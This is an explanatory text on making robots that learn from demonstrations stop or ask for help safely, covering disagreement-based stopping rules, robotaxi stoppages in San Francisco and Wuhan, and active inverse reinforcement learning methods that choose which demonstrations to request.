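Wigness and colleagues taught an outdoor robot to follow a road edge from four demonstrations. Even with 30, the bound Z/m would be 65, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

Getting recordings from the new environment is a larger obstacle, because nobody has recorded an expert handling an unforeseen hazard. If a person drives the robot there by remote control, the software can usually record the steering commands too, and the robot can learn from them directly. The method suits places where many people already drive with only a camera recording. The theorem gives no assurance when there are few demonstrations and the setting is unforeseen, but a robot can still stop when policies output different actions.

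#### Experts who vary their actions

A policy that imitates a person may include some randomness, and two such policies may differ slightly at every step. For such policies, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total for any validator exceeds a limit, θ. It measures the difference between the base policy's action probabilities, p, and a validator's, q, by the squared Hellinger distance:

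d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a))

Suppose θ is 0.1. If the base policy turns left 50 per cent of the time and a validator does 60 per cent of the time, each step adds 0.005, so the robot stops after about 20 steps. If the base policy turns left 90 per cent of the time and the validator 10 per cent, the first step adds 0.4, so the robot stops at once.

Learning takes more data when the expert's actions vary. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many demonstrations if the expert always acts the same way. Goel and colleagues prove that with a varying expert it takes at least eight times as many in the worst case, if the base policy must be one of the candidates.

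The guarantee also weakens quickly if the expert's policy is not among the candidates. If the best candidate departs from the expert in 1 per cent of runs, the bounds on the stopping rate and the extra cost are both about 60 per cent at best, even with unlimited data.

### Tests with thirty demonstrations

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on a pendulum, three Atari games and a simulated two-legged walker, with only 30 demonstrations for each. They trained a collection of networks to stand in for the full set of survivors, and mostly kept the most accurate ones. They chose the limit on disagreement so that the policy stopped in at most 5 of 100 new runs in the training environment. When the policy stopped in the new environment, the expert took over.

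A cloned policy that never stops performs worse than the expert, and the last column of the table shows how much of that gap the policy that stops closed.

| Task | New environment | Stops in training environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
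| Walker | motors at 40% of their torque | 1.6% | 51% |

These results are far better than the theorem guarantees with so little data. But the careful choice of validators, which is central to the proof, made a clear difference only for the pendulum, where randomly chosen validators left 27 per cent of the gap open, compared with 0.2 per cent for those chosen by the game. On the other four tasks, random validators and a simple ensemble vote did about as well as the game's choices.

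Whether the validators could disagree mattered more. On the walker, validators that were retrained copies of the base policy closed 16 per cent of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with it on recordings from the new environment closed 51 per cent. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, and the copies never stopped the policy. Driving ensembles have the same weakness when all their models are wrong together. Training the validators to disagree addresses this weakness, but it again depends on recordings from the new environment.

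The method also fails when a disturbance leaves the robot in states that look familiar. After a single shove at the start of a run, it did not narrow the walker's performance gap at all. In one variant of Space Invaders, handing control to the expert late was worse than never stopping. None of the tests involved navigation, and the expert was always a trained program that could take over instantly.

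### After the stop

The main theorem ignores what happens after the robot stops, so it does not penalise a car for halting on a railway crossing. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version that evaluates the whole run, with the expert completing it after the robot stops. They acknowledge that this assumes an expert who can take over at any time without penalty.

The person taking over may also make mistakes. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, considered a car trained in a simulator without ambulances and a human driver who copes badly with trucks. Their software estimates the probability that each will make a serious, systematic mistake in the current state and gives control to whichever is less likely to make one, so the person drives near ambulances and the car drives itself near trucks.

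In a fruit-catching game and a simple driving simulation, this method did almost as well as the best possible hand-over rule. The "person" in these tests was a program. The method does not cover situations that neither driver can handle, because it still picks one of them to drive when both probabilities are high.

Stops also become more expensive when many robots stop together. Goel and colleagues can limit the stopping rate in the new environment only to

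Z/m + d

where d measures, from 0 to 1, how much the expert's sequences of states differ between the two environments. A change that affects almost every route puts d close to 1, and the limit then disappears.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

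Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a major power failure, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also describes the taxis freezing and causing traffic jams.

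Waymo's system is not learned from demonstrations alone. Its engineers designed the four-way-stop rule and the confirmation requests, so the incident is evidence about the problems stopping can cause rather than about how the driving policy was learned.

Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data reported in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

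#### How a backlog grows

A Waymo director told city supervisors at a hearing that the cars mostly crossed dark intersections without help early in the power cut, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Requests for help built up as the cars met more dark signals into the evening. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, according to KQED.

Such an arrangement can fail quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, so the team receives about 17 requests a minute. During a power cut, each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving, which would produce 100 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The queue grows until the average wait is 15 minutes. Each car then sends one request every 25 minutes, so the team can just keep up, but the cars stand still 60 per cent of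 the time.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Operators who help each car separately may not notice that one has to move before another can.

#### When stopping is worth it

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and staffing. More staff would shorten the queue. More decisive cars would make fewer requests, but they might cross when they should have waited.

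The right balance depends on how harmful a stop is at the time. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong action at an intersection and 2 for a stop. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a wrong action is above 2 per cent. If the streets are already jammed and the penalty for a stop is 20, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. SeqRejectron can't make this adjustment because it has no information about the penalties. It would stop if two policies passed a lamp post on different sides, even if both sides were safe.

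### Later stoppages

On 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot as the lowest-risk option. Several vehicles behind them failed to stop in time and hit them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

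Police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. By September, Baidu had restored service in parts of the city but had not published the exact cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Unfamiliar surroundings apparently did not cause the failure, but the incident shows that stopping on the spot can itself be dangerous. A draft national standard described by 凤凰网 would require a car's on-board system to handle such a situation when the connection or remote assistance fails.

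Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that flooded streets stopped several Waymo cars in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 and caused traffic jams. This time Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Withdrawing cars in advance limits how many can get stuck together, but it works only if someone has forecast the hazard.

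Two days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people were directing traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. California had already banned the company's cars from freeways that month after a series of incidents. The car should have held back at the roadblock but did not, the opposite of what happened at the dark traffic lights.

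## Asking for more demonstrations where the robot could be most wrong

A robot that stops in the middle of a run needs help at once, but it can also ask earlier, while the expert is still giving demonstrations. It has to choose what to ask about, because the expert's time is limited and most situations would teach the robot little. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot ask about the situations where its current policy could lose the most reward.

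### Finding the costliest possible mistake

Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, repeats five steps:

1. Draw a sample of rewards from the posterior.
2. Plan with the most probable reward. This gives the robot's current policy, π.
3. For each state s and each sampled reward R, calculate how much less π would collect from there than the best policy for R: loss(s, R) = V_best(s, R) − V_π(s, R).
4. In each state, take the 95th percentile of these losses, the value that 95 per cent of them do not exceed. In finance this is the *value at risk*, or VaR.
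5. Ask the expert for the right action in the state with the highest percentile, and add the answer to the demonstrations.

DAgger, in contrast, asks about whichever states the learner happens to reach.

Suppose a robot may start at any of three junctions. At A, it can cross one cell of grass or one of gravel. At B, it can cross two cells of water or go around them over four cells of grass. At C, both exits cross three cells of water. The posterior sample contains four rewards, and the robot plans with reward 1, so it takes the grass at A and the water at B.

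| Reward | Grass | Gravel | Water | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −10 | 1 | 12 | 0 |

With four samples, the 95th percentile is the largest loss, which is 1 at A, 12 at B and 0 at C. The robot therefore asks for a demonstration at B.

Asking where the action is most uncertain gives a different result. At A, two rewards favour grass and two favour gravel, so the entropy is 1. At B, three favour the water and one favours the detour, so the entropy is 0.81. The robot would ask at A, where the answer can raise its reward by at most 1. It might equally ask at C, where an expert would use each exit half the time and the entropy is also 1. Crossing the water at C could lower the reward by anything from 0 to 30, but the robot has no way around it, so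 seeing which exit the expert chooses doesn't help.

The answer at B is much more useful. Suppose the four rewards start out almost equally probable and the expert's actions follow the exponential model described earlier. If the expert goes around the water, the probability of reward 4 rises from 25 to 88 per cent. The robot then plans with reward 4 and avoids water wherever it can.

Brown and colleagues show the same contrast on a small grid of coloured cells. Both methods first selected the same cell for a demonstration. The entropy method then selected another cell beside blue terrain, although a robot starting there could not avoid the blue. ActiveVaR selected a cell beside yellow terrain, where a demonstration could change the route.

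A percentile has a weakness too, because it ignores how large the losses beyond it are. If only three of 100 sampled rewards made the water at B disastrous, the 95th percentile there would be 0 and the robot would not ask. Conditional value at risk would still reflect the danger, because it averages the loss over the worst five samples, which gives 7.2.

### How many questions it took

On random 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than random questions or questions chosen by entropy. Brown and colleagues plot these results but don't report how many questions each method needed to reach a given loss. On a grid with few informative places, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. On the random grids, where almost any question was informative, ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was smaller when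 the expert judged the robot's routes instead of supplying actions.

For those judgments, the robot drove eight steps from the riskiest state and the expert marked the good and bad stretches. An earlier method, ARC, learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, longer than a person could reasonably wait, while ActiveVaR took a hundredth of a second.

In another test, a robot learned where to put a vase on a cluttered table. One demonstration cannot show whether the vase belongs in the centre of the table or near a particular object. The software therefore generated 50 arrangements of the objects and requested a demonstration for the one with the highest 95th percentile of placement error. Over 100 trials, this gave smaller errors than requesting demonstrations for random arrangements. A program supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers used the real robot only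 to check the learned rewards.

The test closest to navigation used a simulated three-lane road. As the initial demonstrations grew from 5 to 20 steps, the questions shifted to rarer situations that the demonstrations had not covered. Brown and colleagues show examples of these questions, but not how much the answers improved the driving.

### When the robot has enough demonstrations

ActiveVaR stops asking for demonstrations when the percentile in every state falls below a limit, ε, that the designer chooses. The test comes from *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), which applies it to the average loss over the robot's possible starting states. The paper requires the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1, because doubling every weight would double every loss.

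They also allow for sampling error. Their software draws 10,000 rewards, discards the first 100 and keeps every twentieth of the rest, leaving 495. The 95th percentile of the losses is about the 471st smallest, but the software uses the 478th to be 95 per cent confident of not underestimating the percentile.

An older bound needs no posterior. It assumes that all the reward weight is on the feature whose count differs most between the expert's routes and the robot's. Brown and Niekum compared the two bounds on a small grid where reaching the goal was worth 0.5. After two demonstrations, the sampled bound was below 0.0074. The older bound needed a third demonstration, although the third contained no new information about the reward.

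The sampled bound can be too low if the software overestimates the expert's skill. Brown and Niekum simulated an expert who acted at random a fifth of the time. When the software assumed a nearly perfect expert, it treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true loss. A robot using that bound would stop asking for demonstrations too soon. With more modest assumptions about the expert's skill, the bound was accurate.

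ε is easier to choose as a percentage, so Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy. A result of 5 per cent then means, with high confidence, that the robot collects at least 95 per cent of the possible reward. This works only if the best value is positive, which it often isn't when rewards are penalties for crossing terrain. At junction B, the best route under reward 4 has a value of −8, so a loss of 12 becomes −150 per cent and would pass the test for any positive ε.

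Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended such bounds to Atari games by learning from ranked demonstrations, which takes much less computation. In Breakout, a learned policy scored 401 points, although the best demonstration had scored 32. The lower bound on its predicted reward was −370, possibly because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 but had a higher bound of 1. After the software added one ranked run of each policy to the demonstrations, the bounds became 289 for the learned policy and −13.5 for the other. The first bound underestimated the learned policy but did reflect how uncertain the demonstrations had left its quality, and the two added runs were enough to rank the policies correctly.

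### A guarantee for the questions

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which ActiveVaR selects the less useful query. At a first junction, one route is worth +2 and the other −2. Both lead to a second junction, where one route is worth +10 and the other −10. The robot does not know which route is which at either junction.

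Suppose that later rewards count for 90 per cent as much as immediate ones. From the first junction, two wrong guesses lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. From the second, a wrong guess loses 20. ActiveVaR therefore queries the expert at the first junction. If half the runs start at each junction, this query reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a query at the second would reduce it to 1. Having the expert drive the whole route from the first junction avoids the problem, because one demonstration then shows the right choice at both junctions.

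Their own method, PAC-EIG, separates the two decisions. It calculates the loss from one wrong action, assuming every later action is the best one. For each state and alternative action, it labels this loss as zero, small or large. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to reveal the most about the labels.

The aim is a policy that is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is below ε. Bajgar and colleagues prove that until the robot reaches this standard, there is always a question with at least a certain expected amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually be enough. With S states and A actions, the expected number of questions is at most

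4 log 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²]

where β measures how consistently the expert chooses good actions and γ is again the discount. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion questions.

In practice, the robot needed far fewer questions. On 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot is expected to visit often met the standard of ε = δ = 0.1 by the fiftieth question. The unweighted version, which the theorems cover, did about as well as ActiveVaR, so the advantage on these grids came from the weighting. The theorem is useful mainly as proof that the robot eventually stops asking questions.

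On 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. A third kind of grid contained mud, water and lava with unknown rewards, and a "jail" cell that the robot could not leave. An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's action is least predictable, chose the jail every time and learned nothing, because all actions there are equally useless and the expert picks among them at random. PAC-EIG found the best policy within ten demonstrations on all 16 versions of this grid.

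Bajgar and colleagues tested only on grids, and they gave the software the effects of the robot's actions and the expert's level of consistency in advance. The guarantee also depends on the posterior, so it covers only rewards that the model includes.

### A sentence in place of more demonstrations

Some ambiguities are easier to settle in words. If every paved road in the demonstrations was flat, a person can say that the slope is what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions this way to teach a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person.

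A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", along with a description of the 19 numbers that make up the state. It returns a *mask*, a list of which numbers matter. Training then penalises any reward that changes when an irrelevant number does:

total error = IRL error + λ × Σ |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the numbers marked as irrelevant. The software changes each by a random amount between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

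A comparison method that used the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach similar accuracy in picking the better of two routes. Hwang and colleagues also tested the rewards on a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations in which experts moved the arm by hand. Masks from the language model reduced the loss from choosing the wrong route by 44.8 per cent, and perfect masks by 59.4 per cent, so mistakes in the masks removed about a quarter of the possible improvement. None of these tests involved navigation.

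#### When the mask is wrong

The simplest way to apply a mask is to set the numbers marked irrelevant to zero. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot has no information about where the laptop is, and no number of demonstrations can teach it to keep away. When Hwang and colleagues applied the language model's masks this way, the results were poor, especially with more demonstrations.

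The penalty is more forgiving. If the reward is a weighted sum, the random change averages one half, so the penalty in each state is λ/2 times the size of the weight. This pulls the weight towards zero with constant force. Demonstrations that clearly avoid the laptop can overcome the pull, although the weight ends up smaller than it should be. For an unseen hazard like mud, no demonstrations oppose the pull, so the weight goes to zero. Even a correct mask would not be enough, since it marks mud as important but not as good or bad.

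With clear instructions, the language model kept every number that mattered, and its only mistakes were including unnecessary ones. Vague instructions such as "Stay away" were harder. For these, the model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path and then rewrote the instruction, recovering the intended meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. Rewriting removed many unnecessary numbers, but the share of important numbers that the masks kept fell from 91 to 88 per cent, which matters more for safety.

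#### Naming the uncertain feature

A robot can also say which demonstrations it needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a mug is always upright, the person was probably controlling its angle. If its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the distance or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot then says it is uncertain about this distance and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

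Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour before asking. The researchers chose the feature in advance, so the study tested the effect of naming it, not the robot's ability to find it.

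In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the person only chooses between two routes that differ in the uncertain feature. In simulation, with few questions, this did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard way of choosing the pairs. A language model helps decide which features are irrelevant, and the software pushes their weights towards zero. When the robot names the features it is uncertain about, the software also treats the answer as reflecting only those features, so the person's choices cannot correct the weight of a feature that the language model wrongly judged irrelevant.

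### Hazards that prompt no question

All these methods measure uncertainty within a model that somebody has already built. Suppose that model is incomplete because the table of four rewards has no water column. Crossing the water cells at junction B is then worth 0 under every sampled reward, while the detour is worth −4 or −8. Crossing is the better choice under all four rewards, so the loss at B falls from 12 to 0. The largest loss anywhere is now 1, at junction A. If the designer has set ε at 2, the robot stops asking for demonstrations and drives into the water.

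Adding water to the feature list is not enough if none of the available maps contains any. The weight on water is then uncertain, but it doesn't affect the loss on any of those maps, so the robot doesn't ask about it. The robot needs a different map. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let it choose one from a fixed set. Their software requests the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

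In a test with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way did as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. The software often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. When an expert wanders at random in such a maze, it shows that no reachable cell is better than another. The version with a proven guarantee starts by going through the mazes in turn, and it needed about 60 demonstrations to do as well.

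Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss in an environment outside the set. One part of this limit shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that no environment in the set can reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. If none of the robot's maps contain water, the reward's weight on water belongs to this second part.

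The test based on variation between demonstrations would also miss the mud in the simulated village. No demonstrated route had any mud, so the amount did not vary, and the software would infer that the person had been carefully controlling it.

The designers can reduce the problem by listing more features. In both papers, Merker and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied a list, and note that a language model could write it from a description of the task. Such a list might well include water. Raw measurements can help too, as they did in Lavaland, if the hazard produces readings outside the familiar range.

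An expert's behaviour can also reveal that a feature is missing. If the expert goes around the water at junction B, a robot without a water feature cannot explain the detour well, because the four rewards give that route a probability of at most 1.8 per cent. Merker and colleagues cite methods that flag behaviour their models cannot explain. But the robot would not request a demonstration at B, because its expected loss there is zero, so the expert would have to offer one unprompted.
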